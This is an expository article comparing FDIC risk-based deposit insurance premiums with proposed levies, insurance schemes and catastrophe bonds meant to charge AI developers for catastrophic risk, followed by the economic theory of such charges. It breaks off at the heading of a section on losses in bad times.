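# Risk-based deposit insurance premiums as a guide to charging AI developers for catastrophic risk

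## How deposit insurance is paid for, and what an AI risk levy would be

A risk-based deposit insurance premium is a charge that a bank pays to insure its customers' deposits, at a rate that rises with the bank's measured risk. In the United States, banks pay it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency that Congress created in 1933 and that has charged banks by risk since 1993. Several writers on artificial intelligence now propose a similar charge on the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, and some name the FDIC as a model. AI developers have never paid such a charge, so most of the evidence on how it works comes from banking.

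### What the FDIC insures, and who pays

The FDIC began insuring deposits in 1934, after more than 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, and no depositor has lost insured money since. According to *Deposit Insurance at a Glance* (2024), an FDIC brochure for bank customers, the insurance protects money in checking and savings accounts, money market deposit accounts and certificates of deposit if the bank fails. It covers up to $250,000 per depositor, per bank and per category of ownership (a single account and a joint account count separately). It does not cover shares, bonds, mutual funds or crypto assets, or losses from theft or fraud.

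Most accounts, including *Deposit Insurance* by the finance economist George Pennacchi (2009), give two reasons for having such insurance. The first is that small savers cannot easily judge whether a bank is sound, and insurance means they don't have to. The second is that insurance helps prevent bank runs. A bank promises depositors their money on demand but lends it out in loans that are hard to sell quickly. If enough depositors become afraid and withdraw at once, the bank has to sell those loans at fire-sale prices, so the fear that a bank will fail can itself make it fail. Insured depositors have no reason to rush to withdraw their money.

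Banks pay for deposit insurance through premiums, which the FDIC calls assessments. The premiums go into the Deposit Insurance Fund, which the FDIC draws on when a bank fails. Diane Ellis, who then directed the FDIC's insurance and research division, explains in *Deposit Insurance Funding* (2013) why the agency collects the money in advance. If it collected only after failures, the failed banks would contribute nothing and the surviving banks would pay for them, usually in a bad year. The FDIC can also borrow from the US Treasury through a line of credit, but banks must by law repay whatever it borrows.

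The usual measure of the fund's strength is the reserve ratio, which is the fund's balance as a share of the deposits it insures. The balance stood at $161.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), and the FDIC (2026) put the reserve ratio at 1.48 percent. These figures imply insured deposits of about $10.9 trillion. The legal minimum for the ratio is 1.35 percent, and the FDIC's long-run target is 2 percent. Ellis says a 2 percent ratio would have kept the fund's balance above zero through both of the banking crises since 1980.

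### How the FDIC computes a premium

A bank's premium is a rate multiplied by an assessment base. The FDIC quotes rates in basis points, or hundredths of one percent, so 10 basis points means 10 cents a year for every $100 of base. The base used to be a bank's domestic deposits. In 2011, on instructions from Congress, the FDIC changed it to roughly the bank's total liabilities, or its assets minus its owners' equity. The rate comes from a published table called the rate schedule.

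A small bank with $1 billion of assets, $100 million of which its owners financed, has an assessment base of about $900 million. Chris Summers of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City reported in August 2026 that established banks with less than $10 billion of assets face initial rates from 5 to 32 basis points. This bank would owe $450,000 a year at the lowest rate and $2.88 million at the highest. The schedule's spread, the difference between those rates, is 27 basis points, or $2.43 million a year for this bank.

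The general level of rates determines how fast the insurance fund grows, but any reward for being safer has to come from the spread between the lowest and highest rates. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed lowering the range for small banks to between 3 and 30 basis points. The lowest premium for the bank in the example would fall by 40 percent, from $450,000 to $270,000, but the bank would still save the same $2.43 million by paying the lowest rate instead of the highest.

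A bank's position in the range depends on its financial ratios and its CAMELS rating, the score government examiners give it after inspecting its books and management. The letters stand for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners mark each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They set the overall mark by judgment rather than by averaging the six, and they keep the rating confidential.

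### The flat rate and its two faults

For nearly sixty years, until the end of 1992, every insured bank paid the same rate, as the law that set up the FDIC required. From 1935 to 1990, Pennacchi writes, the rate was one-twelfth of one percent of deposits, or about 8.3 basis points. From 1950 the FDIC usually rebated part of the premium, because the fund had grown large and bankers objected to the cost. The rebates stopped in the 1980s when losses mounted.

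A flat rate puts no price on moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. Suppose that insured deposits supply all $900 million of the example bank's borrowed money, and that its managers can either make safe loans or invest in a venture with even odds of gaining or losing $300 million. On average the venture earns nothing. But because the owners have limited liability, they gain $300 million if it succeeds and lose only their own $100 million if it fails, for an average gain of $100 million. That gain comes entirely from the insurer, which covers the remaining $200 million of a failure and so loses $100 million on average.

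Uninsured lenders would guard against this by demanding a higher interest rate from the gambling bank or limiting its investments by contract, which economists call market discipline. Insured depositors have no reason to do either. Under the old flat rate, the bank would have paid a premium of $750,000 whichever course its managers chose.

The other fault is cross-subsidy, in which safer banks pay extra so that riskier banks can pay less than their risk costs. If nine of ten equal-sized banks each cost the fund an average of 4 basis points a year and the tenth costs it 44, a flat rate of 8 basis points covers the total. The nine then pay double what they cost, and the tenth pays less than a fifth of what it costs. Cross-subsidy tends to occur together with moral hazard, which concerns how banks behave, but cross-subsidy concerns who pays and would exist even if no bank ever changed its behavior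 in response to a premium.

Pennacchi says this crude arrangement lasted so long largely because governments have trouble assessing risk. He quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who asked in 1993 whether a government could plausibly charge banks in Texas more than banks in Idaho, or firms in Houston more than firms in Dallas. Stiglitz thought any such distinction "might be quickly labeled unfair". Private lenders, however, draw such distinctions every day. The arrangement also lasted because few banks failed for most of the period, which made the subsidy easy to ignore. Ellis notes that the adequacy of the fund was not a pressing concern until the 1980s.

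### The failures of the 1980s and the 1991 mandate

More than 2,900 banks and thrifts (institutions that specialize in mortgage lending) failed between 1980 and 1994, at a total cost that Ellis puts at almost $200 billion. The separate fund that insured thrifts went bankrupt, and taxpayers paid roughly $125 billion. The fund for commercial banks narrowly avoided needing taxpayers' money. According to the FDIC's *A Remarkable Turnaround*, a chapter of the agency's history, the fund was insolvent by $7 billion in 1991, and more than 1,000 further banks were on the agency's list of problem institutions.

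Congress responded in two steps, according to *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020), a paper by four members of the agency's staff. In 1989 Congress set a minimum reserve ratio of 1.25 percent and told the FDIC to study premiums that varied with risk. The FDIC reported in December 1990 and asked for the power to charge them. Its two reasons matched the two faults of the flat rate: risk-based premiums would reduce cross-subsidy and give banks a financial incentive to control their risks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 required such premiums by 1994. It directed the agency to consider the kinds and concentrations of a bank's assets and liabilities, the likely size of any loss to the fund, and any other factors the agency thought relevant. The FDIC started a year early, on January 1, 1993, with rates that ran only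 from 23 to 31 basis points.

Bank failures then fell quickly, from 127 in 1992 to one in 1997. This does not show that the new premiums worked, because much else changed in the same years. The 1991 Act also required regulators to impose increasingly strict restrictions on any bank whose capital ran low, and to close it if its capital nearly ran out and it did not promptly make up the shortfall. Short-term interest rates fell from 7.75 percent in the spring of 1990 to about 3 percent in 1993, and the economy began a long expansion. Isolating the effect of the premiums requires comparing banks whose premiums changed with similar banks whose premiums did not.

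### What an AI risk levy would be

An AI risk levy is a compulsory charge on AI developers that rises with the catastrophic risk a public body judges each developer to create. Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm to very large numbers of people, for instance from a pandemic engineered with an AI system's help or from AI systems that escape human control. Like a deposit insurance premium, the levy needs a rate that depends on risk and a base to multiply that rate by.

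Under a levy, a developer that tests and secures its systems thoroughly would pay less each year than a careless one with equal revenue, even if neither had broken a rule or hurt anyone. A tax on revenue would charge both the same amount. A regulator can fine the careless developer only after showing that it broke a rule, so the developer pays nothing for risks that no rule forbids. Liability makes it pay only after harm, when the victims sue. That may not deter it at all from risking a catastrophe, since a company can lose no more than it owns. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it could not pay for the harm it might cause. Private insurance can be priced by risk, as a levy is, but it is a contract that an insurer may refuse to sell. The insurer will also normally cap what it pays out, and it sets the price according to its own exposure rather than the public's.

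A bank's FDIC premium also buys a promise that its depositors will get their money back, while a levy need not buy the developer anything. The proceeds of a levy could go into a fund for victims or for emergency response, or to the Treasury, and a developer that had paid in full might still face lawsuits and fines.

The case for charging AI developers is nonetheless similar, because in both industries the charge puts a price on losses that the firm would otherwise leave to others. AI developers' shareholders have limited liability, so other people would bear any losses from a catastrophe that exceeded the company's assets. Most of those people would have had no contract with the company, and so no chance to ask for better terms. The specific moral hazard found in banking is absent, since AI developers have no depositors whom government insurance has relieved of the need to monitor them.

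### Two tests for a risk-based charge

A charge of this kind, whether on banks or on AI developers, has to vary with each firm's risk, and the variation has to change what firms do.

A charge can fail the first test because nobody can measure the risk, or because the people who set the rates choose not to act on the measurements they have. Either way, the result is compression, where firms with very different risks pay nearly the same rate. A charge that passes the first test can still fail the second if the difference in rates is too small to matter compared with the profit from taking the risk, or if firms find a way to improve their scores without becoming safer.

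At the industry's average return on assets in the second quarter of 2026, which was 1.37 percent, the example bank would earn $13.7 million a year. The $2.43 million spread between the best and worst rates is nearly 18 percent of that profit, enough for a board of directors to notice. But it is tiny compared with the $100 million that the owners stood to gain on average from the venture described earlier. That venture is deliberately extreme, but it shows why the size of a spread cannot be judged without knowing what a firm stands to gain from risk. A charge that fails only the second test does not make anyone safer, but it may still be worth having because it makes risky firms pay more of their own costs.

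### How banks differ from AI developers

The FDIC insured 4,238 institutions in mid-2026, while a levy on the developers of the most advanced AI would fall on a handful of companies. With so few firms, there would be little to compare, and each rate would be a public judgment of a named company. This would worsen the problem Stiglitz raised about Houston and Dallas.

The record of losses differs even more. The FDIC can study thousands of bank failures to see what the banks had in common beforehand. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind a levy would price, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how likely one is or which developers are more likely to cause one.

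The FDIC's exposure is limited to the roughly $10.9 trillion of deposits it insures, and the agency recovers part of what it pays out by selling failed banks' assets. The harm from an AI catastrophe might have no limit, and no fund could be sure of covering it. Even the limited losses in banking are hard to price. Pennacchi points out that car insurers can predict next year's claims because accidents are largely independent of one another, whereas banks fail in clusters during economic downturns. Because losses are low in most years and ruinous in a few, past losses are a poor guide to the average annual cost.

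Some of these differences between banks and AI developers also exist among banks. When the FDIC refined its premiums in the 2000s, it had abundant data on how examiners' ratings of small banks had changed over time, and could work out which financial ratios predicted trouble. Ellis writes that it had no comparable data for the largest banks. It relied on capital levels, examiners' ratings and the grades that credit rating agencies gave to the banks' debt. As the financial crisis began, neither set of ratings adequately reflected how much the banks' risks had diverged. The largest banks are the closer precedent for a levy on a few AI companies, and the FDIC found their risks harder to tell apart than those of small banks.

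## Proposals to charge AI developers according to risk

Between late 2023 and early 2026, writers on AI policy published at least five proposals to make developers pay according to the catastrophic risk they create. All of them respond to the problem that developers are judgment-proof, meaning that they cannot pay for harms that exceed their wealth. The proposals differ mainly in who pays for the excess. In one, the developer's rivals pay, in another investors do, and in two the government does. Under the fifth, AI companies pay the public in advance for permission to take the risk.

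### Making rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025), a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other leading developers must pay the rest. He took the idea from state guaranty associations, through which solvent insurers cover the policyholders of a bankrupt one. Each developer would pay in proportion to its riskiness. Friedman suggests approximating riskiness with a formula based on computing power, revenue from AI products and the number of parameters in a developer's models (the values adjusted during training), which he compares to the way the FDIC calculates premiums.

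Suppose a developer worth $100 billion causes $500 billion of harm and loses everything. If its four rivals have risk scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, they split the remaining $400 billion in those proportions, so the riskiest pays $160 billion and the safest $40 billion. They pay nothing before the disaster. If such a disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected cost is $160 million a year for the riskiest rival and $40 million for the safest.

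Friedman expects developers to reduce their own risk to lower their share. He also expects them to watch and pressure one another, since each would owe money for the others' failures. They might share tools for keeping AI systems under control, agree on outside audits, or form a mutual insurer that charges its members by risk. Developers would have a reason to pressure one another under any formula, even if they all paid equal shares.

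A developer might also take less care if its rivals would cover part of the damage. Friedman's main safeguard against this moral hazard is to make rivals pay only after the responsible developer has exhausted its own funds. But he worries that bankruptcy could interrupt valuable safety work or pass the company's assets to a less scrupulous owner. He therefore considers other triggers, including a fixed dollar amount and a decision by a public authority. He does not settle on a trigger or give weights for the formula.

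Under shared residual liability, the surviving developers would have to pay the whole bill after a disaster. The FDIC avoids this by collecting premiums in advance. Shared liability also cannot raise more than the whole industry owns, and Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

### Selling the risk to investors

A developer could instead raise the money beforehand. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil (2026) adapt the catastrophe bond, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. They argue that ordinary insurers cannot cover extreme AI risks because there is no record of past losses to base prices on, and the losses from one disaster could exceed any single insurer's capital.

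The developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell the bond. The entity would hold investors' money as collateral, and the developer would pay them a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a defined type of catastrophe occurred, investors would lose some or all of the collateral, which would go toward paying for the harm. The coupon would consist of a base rate and a surcharge that varied with the developer's score on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices and operational controls.

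Reti and Weil expect safer developers to pay less, much as companies with good credit ratings borrow more cheaply. They also expect developers to publish more about their risks and to accept outside audits, because investors would need the information. They suggest that an industry consortium or a standards authority could build the index from the work of existing safety evaluators, but they do not say which factors it would include or how large the surcharge would be.

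Reti and Weil estimate the price by first assuming an average loss of 2 percent of the collateral a year. Investors in catastrophe bonds demand a multiple of the expected loss on top of it, and Reti and Weil assume a multiple of 4 to 6 because the risk is so uncertain. The coupon is then 2% + (4 to 6) × 2%, or 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million would support collateral of $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

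The initial bonds are small compared with catastrophic losses. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to regulate advanced AI, counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion, so the first bonds would cover less than half of even the smallest such loss. The reward for safety might also be small. A surcharge that varied by four percentage points would change the annual charge on $100 million of collateral by $4 million. That is not much more than the $2.43 million difference between the highest and lowest premiums for a bank with $1 billion of assets. Reti and Weil say leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance.

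They leave the definition of a catastrophe to be settled by experiment. A bond that pays when a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment, but it is hard to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. A bond could also pay when AI losses across the whole industry exceed a set total. This would avoid arguments over who was at fault but would weaken each developer's incentive to be careful.

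Investors also have reason to be cautious because an AI disaster would probably cause AI companies' shares to fall, whereas hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. Bondholders could therefore lose money on their bonds and their stocks at the same time. Reti and Weil suggest they could hedge by betting against technology stocks. The charge would also be voluntary unless regulators made the bonds a condition of a license, so a careless developer could decline to issue any.

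### Bringing in the government

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three tiers of insurance. Developers of the most advanced models would have to buy private liability insurance. An industry-run pool would cover recurring, non-catastrophic losses. The federal government would cover extreme losses through reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

Stetler recommends an insurance structure for AI modeled partly on nuclear power. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), under the Price-Anderson Act private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a reactor accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. In return for covering the largest AI losses, the government could demand security measures, disclosure or a contribution from premiums. The nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest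 net revenue.

Federal terrorism insurance, which Stetler also cites, recovers money after an attack. The government pays most of the insured losses above a threshold; if total losses stay below limits set by law, the Treasury must then recoup much or all of what it spent through surcharges on later commercial insurance premiums (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit 2026). These surcharges repay the government, but they do not reward anyone for taking precautions before the attack.

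Carpenter and colleagues want to copy a different part of the program for AI. Each year the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack in detail and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combined a hijacked cargo plane crashing into data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. Similar exercises for AI would help estimate the size of possible losses, which is one part of setting a risk-based charge, but not how likely a disaster was or which developer was more likely to cause it.

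Stetler expects the three tiers to align developers' incentives with those of the people downstream and to turn safety practices into standards that insurers can use. His abstract gives no formula for grading developers or price for the federal tier. Any such scheme also needs a law that makes developers liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), responding to the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance without liability will not make companies bear the costs they cause. Friedman says the same of his own plan, because developers' rivals have little to fear if courts rarely find the developers liable.

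In the design closest to the FDIC, the government would insure developers directly, without a private insurer. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes a compulsory government program that would cover developers' liability for disasters that no private insurer could cover. A companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024), leaves smaller risks to compulsory private insurance. Developers would pay the government a fee for each training run above a threshold of effective compute, which is the number of calculations adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

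A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate how likely each one was. A one in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, for example, is an expected loss of $10 million. Trout prefers a survey because a government agency would struggle to learn as much as the developers know. Developers could also report the risk their private information implied without revealing the information itself.

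The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum to pay experts for honest answers. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn a bonus if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if the average prediction is that 20 percent of experts will put the chance of a disaster above one in 1,000, and 30 percent do, those 30 percent earn a bonus. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so an expert who expects most others to be honest can expect to earn the most by being honest too.

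Developers would still gain from understating the risk, since they pay the fee. Trout proposes either making the rewards for honesty very large or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. The second remedy would give developers a new incentive to exaggerate the risk, because doing so could raise their competitors' fees. Trout would also make sure that the vast majority of respondents were independent experts, and would fine collusion heavily.

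Part of the money would return to the industry as funding for safety research, through a matching formula called quadratic financing. The formula adds up the square roots of the private contributions to a project and squares the result, so research that many developers want gets the most public money. If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government supplies $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the total is (√4)² = $4 million and the government adds nothing.

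Trout expects the fee to lead developers to take the socially best level of care and to show them which risks they must reduce to pay less. He contrasts it with Weil's earlier proposal that courts award punitive damages for smaller harms that correlate with uninsurable ones. Trout thinks that signal would be too noisy, and that companies might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures. He gives no figure for the fee or the compute threshold.

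### Paying the public in advance

If a catastrophe kills everyone, no insurer or government will be left to pay, and nobody will be left to make a claim. Insurers would know this, so a company could buy insurance against destroying the world very cheaply. In *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk*, the AI researcher Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2023) concluded that AI companies should instead pay everyone they endanger now, before any catastrophe happens.

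Soares proposes that AI companies pay for permission to put other people at risk. He compares this to the small risk that a plane will crash on the people below. In principle, those people could charge airlines for that risk, which would give airlines a reason to build safer planes. An AI company's premium would be the probability that it destroys the world multiplied by the value of everything humanity's future might contain. Soares wants premiums to depend on how companies behave and to make reckless development unaffordable.

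Charges based on expected loss would be large even if the world were conservatively valued at twenty years of its economic output, or very roughly $2,000 trillion. A company would owe $2 billion for a one in a million chance of destroying the world and $2 trillion for a one in 1,000 chance. Whether it could bear the charge or had to shut down would depend on the estimated probability.

Soares left open how to assess the probability and whether people not yet born should count. He would let companies pay partly in shares of the wealth their AI might create, though he noted that the future is not entirely theirs to give away. He did not expect governments to adopt the idea, and he advocates an internationally enforced shutdown of AI development instead.

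### Whether the charges depend on care

| Design | Who pays | Base | Measure of risk | When | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared residual liability (Friedman) | Rivals of the developer at fault | Damages it cannot pay | Compute, parameter count, revenue | After a catastrophe | Victims |
| Catastrophe bonds (Reti and Weil) | Each developer that issues a bond | Collateral | Catastrophic Risk Index | Regularly, as a coupon | Investors; the collateral pays for harm |
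| Three tiers (Stetler) | Developers, with federal reinsurance | No formula in the abstract | No formula in the abstract | Insurance premiums in advance | Private insurers and an industry pool |
| State indemnity (Trout) | Developers above a compute threshold | Effective compute | Survey of experts | At each training run | Government, partly for safety research |
| Apocalypse insurance (Soares) | AI companies | Value of humanity's future | Chance of destroying it | In advance | Everyone at risk |

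Compute, parameter count and revenue measure how large a developer is and how capable its systems are likely to be. Capability affects risk, since a more capable system can do more harm. But a developer that doubled its safety testing would still owe the same share under Friedman's formula, because its compute, parameter count and revenue would not change. To pay less, it would have to train smaller models or sell less.

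The FDIC accounts for a bank's size in the assessment base and, separately, for its risk in the rate. Friedman's formula contains something like the base but has no equivalent of the rate.

Trout criticizes nuclear indemnity fees for much the same fault. The government calculated them by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by fixed amounts, so they gave operators no reason to be more careful except in choosing how powerful a plant to build. His own design only partly avoids this fault. His sample question for the survey is how likely an AI trained with a given amount of compute is to cause a disaster, and the answer would be the same for every developer working at that scale. He also refers to individual fees, which would require questions about particular developers, but he does not explain how the independent experts would learn what precautions each developer takes.

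Of these measures, only Reti and Weil's index would grade safety practices directly, but nobody yet knows whether such a grade could identify the developers most likely to cause harm.

### The position in Congress and elsewhere

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have adopted or formally proposed a charge on AI developers that rises with the risk they pose. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessment recur in both state and international rules. A fee set to cover a regulator's running costs would be risk-based only if it rose with each developer's catastrophic risk.

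Three proposals in the US Congress would go further than these state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.

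None of the published descriptions of these proposals mentions a fee that varies with risk. The most detailed, *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), covers the original FRONTIER bill of July 2026 and lists duties and penalties but no levy. For the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announces civil penalties and emergency powers. A summary might omit a minor funding clause, but probably not a new charge based on catastrophic risk.

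The July bill sorted developers into tiers, again by size. The lowest tier covered anyone who had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The highest covered those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Higher tiers carried more duties, so large developers would have had higher compliance costs however careful they were. The penalty for breaking most of the rules was up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, far more than the $10 million coupon that Reti and Weil imagine, but a developer that broke no rule would pay no penalty.

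Some of these measures could still support a levy later. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would supply some of the liability that Friedman's plan and the insurance schemes need. The July FRONTIER bill would have required the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors, with access to unredacted records, to judge their governance and their precautions against catastrophe. Such an assessment is much closer to a bank examination than a count of compute is. But the assessors would have decided whether a developer's precautions were acceptable rather than grading them from 1 to 5, as bank examiners do, so a levy based only on that verdict would charge the same rate to every developer that passed.

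## Economic theory: when a risk-based charge makes a firm safer

Economists began studying deposit insurance pricing by asking what the insurance is worth to a bank's owners. A flat premium rewards risk-taking. A premium that rises with risk can remove that reward, but only under conditions that are hard to meet in banking and may be harder to meet in AI.

### Deposit insurance as a put option

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price on a set date. *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* (Merton, 1977) showed that deposit insurance in effect gives a bank's owners a put option to sell the bank's assets to the insurer for the amount of its deposits. Suppose the assets of the earlier bank, which has $1 billion of assets and $900 million of insured deposits, fall to $850 million. The insurer takes over the assets, pays the depositors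 $900 million and loses $50 million. If the assets are worth more than $900 million, the insurer pays nothing. The seller of a put option on the assets at a price of $900 million would lose the same amounts.

Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published a formula for pricing options in 1973. Applied to a bank, it gives the fair premium P as

P = D × N(−d₂) − V × N(−d₁)

where d₁ = [ln(V/D) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

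V is the market value of the bank's assets. D is its insured deposits, which the formula treats as its only debt and as earning the risk-free rate of interest. T is the number of years until the insurer next inspects the bank and closes it if it is insolvent. The volatility, σ, is roughly the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in the assets' value. N(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x.

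For a bank with $1 billion of assets and an inspection in one year, the formula gives these premiums:

| | Volatility of 5% | Volatility of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits of $900 million | $0.30 million (3 basis points of deposits) | $7.1 million (79 basis points) |
| Deposits of $950 million | $3.9 million (41 basis points) | $18.9 million (199 basis points) |

Doubling the asset volatility of the bank with $900 million of deposits multiplies its fair premium by almost 24, because a 10 percent fall in assets, which would wipe out the owners, becomes a one-standard-deviation event instead of a two-standard-deviation event. Halving the owners' stake from $100 million to $50 million multiplies the premium by nearly 13. The old flat rate of about 8.3 basis points would have overcharged the safest of these four banks and charged the others a small fraction of what their insurance was worth.

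Under a flat rate, the owners get $6.8 million of extra insurance free when they double the bank's volatility. If the premium rises by $6.8 million at the same time, they gain nothing from the change. But the premium has to follow the bank's choice of risk closely. If the insurer sets it once a year from last year's figures, the owners keep the gain until the next revision.

Banking researchers now routinely apply option pricing to deposit insurance, according to the Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance*, which adapts the approach to digital tokens. The approach requires the market value and volatility of a bank's assets, which are hard to find because most bank loans do not trade. *Pricing deposit insurance in the UK*, a Bank of England paper, estimates both for eight large British banks from their deposits and the stock market value of their shares.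 This estimate is impossible for a small bank whose shares do not trade.

The same paper points out that the date of closure is uncertain too, because the authorities' willingness to support a failing bank depends on the state of the other banks. In the formula, volatility and time matter only through the product σ√T, so leaving a bank uninspected for four years instead of one raises the total cost as much as doubling its volatility.

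### The condition for choosing safety

A fair premium stops owners from profiting at the insurer's expense, but an insurer may want to know something more practical, which is how large a difference in premiums will persuade a risky bank to change. Shoukry (2024), in *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard*, gives a simple condition. Suppose that a bank's profit, π, rises with the risk it takes, α, and falls with the premium it pays, p. The bank is at the highest possible level of risk, ᾱ, and the insurer wants it to move down to α′. The insurer charges a low premium, p′, to banks at or below α′ and a high premium, p″, to banks above it. The bank will prefer to become safer if

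π(ᾱ, p′) − π(ᾱ, p″) > π(ᾱ, p′) − π(α′, p′)

The left side is the profit that a risky bank loses by paying the higher premium. The right side is the profit it would lose by becoming safer. Since π(ᾱ, p′) appears on both sides, the condition simplifies to π(α′, p′) > π(ᾱ, p″), so a safe bank paying the lower premium must earn more than a risky bank paying the higher one.

For the bank with $900 million of deposits, the difference between the FDIC's lowest and highest initial rates, 5 and 32 basis points, is $2.43 million a year. If switching to safer lending would reduce its annual earnings by $2 million and move it from the highest rate to the lowest, the bank would gain $430,000 a year, but if the switch would cost it $3 million, it would do better to keep paying the higher premium.

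A bank can also try to avoid the charge, and Shoukry works through one way of doing so. Let F be the bank's total borrowing, β the share of it that comes from deposits, R(α) its revenue and E(β) its interest costs. If only deposits carry a premium, the bank's profit is

π = R(α) − βFp − E(β)

and a higher premium gives it a reason to reduce β as well as α. Suppose the bank could replace $300 million of deposits with other borrowing that carries no premium but costs 10 basis points more in interest. At a premium of 5 basis points the switch isn't worthwhile. At 32 basis points it saves $960,000 in premiums and costs $300,000 in interest. The higher rate now reduces the bank's profit by only $1.77 million instead of $2.43 million. That is less than the $2 million that safer lending would cost, so the bank stays risky.

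The FDIC closed much of this route when it widened the assessment base in 2011, but others remain. A bank may find a loophole that lets it reclassify deposits at a lower rate. It may also take risks that the insurer's measure of α leaves out and use the income to pay the premium, in which case the charge makes the bank more dangerous.

A bank that satisfies the condition may still not change if its managers know only one kind of lending or its location ties it to one industry. Shoukry therefore calls the condition necessary but not sufficient, though his evidence from American banks in the mid-1990s suggests that the condition held and that banks responded. With only two premium levels, a bank already at α′ gains nothing by becoming safer.

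### When banks know more than the insurer

The condition assumes that the insurer can see how much risk a bank is taking. Martin (2003) writes in *A Guide to Deposit Insurance Reform* that risk-based premiums would eliminate moral hazard completely if the insurer could see this perfectly. In practice, banks know more about their own loans than any insurer does.

An insurer might try to get banks to reveal what they know by offering them a choice of packages, such as a low premium for banks that hold plenty of capital and a high premium for banks that hold little. Ideally, safe banks would pick the first and risky banks the second. Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor (1992), in *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?*, proved that no set of fairly priced packages can sort banks this way in a competitive, deregulated banking industry unless the government subsidizes deposits or the insurer is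 the least risk-averse party in the economy. They found the same for other ways of sorting banks.

As a rough illustration, suppose that, with the same capital, a safe bank costs the insurer 4 basis points and a risky bank costs it 44. With fair prices and full competition, an honest bank of either kind pays what it costs the insurer and earns no excess profit. A risky bank that picks the safe banks' package, which combines a low premium with a higher capital requirement, gets insurance worth 44 basis points for 4. The capital requirement does not deter it, because in the model fairly priced deposits are no cheaper than capital. Subsidizing deposits would make the requirement a deterrent, since a bank that holds more capital takes fewer deposits and so loses some of the subsidy.

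The proof therefore depends on banks having nothing to gain from taking deposits as such. Freixas and Rochet (1995), in *Fair pricing of deposit insurance*, changed that assumption. They found that fair pricing becomes possible once banks have a real economic reason to manage the public's deposits, but that it is never desirable while banks have better information than the insurer. The best schedule in their model balances the cost of banks exploiting what they know against the cost of letting subsidized banks compete with others. On this view, an insurer with poor information should accept some cross-subsidy, and rates that vary less than the true risks are not necessarily a mistake.

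A bank can change its risk after the insurer has set the premium. Prescott (2002) argues in *Can Risk-Based Deposit Insurance Premiums Control Moral Hazard?* that premiums alone cannot control this moral hazard. The insurer also needs examinations to see what the bank is doing, and payments that depend on how the bank's investments turn out.

In a 2004 working paper, Marshall and Prescott explored payments of this kind and recommended that regulators fine weak banks for earning unusually high returns. The example bank's $300 million gamble shows why this might work. A $200 million fine if the gamble succeeds reduces the owners' average gain from $100 million to zero. The regulator does not have to see the bank take the gamble, and it collects the fine when the bank has the money. A fine for failure would not work because a failed bank has no money left to pay it.

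Kupiec and O'Brien (1998), in *Deposit Insurance, Bank Incentives, and the Design of Regulatory Policy*, caution that every formal analysis in this field uses a highly simplified bank. The impossibility proof shows why this matters, since its conclusion changed when Freixas and Rochet altered one assumption. The problem of hidden information does not depend on any one model, however, because a risky bank gains by looking safe whenever that costs less than being safe.

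### Losses that come in bad times

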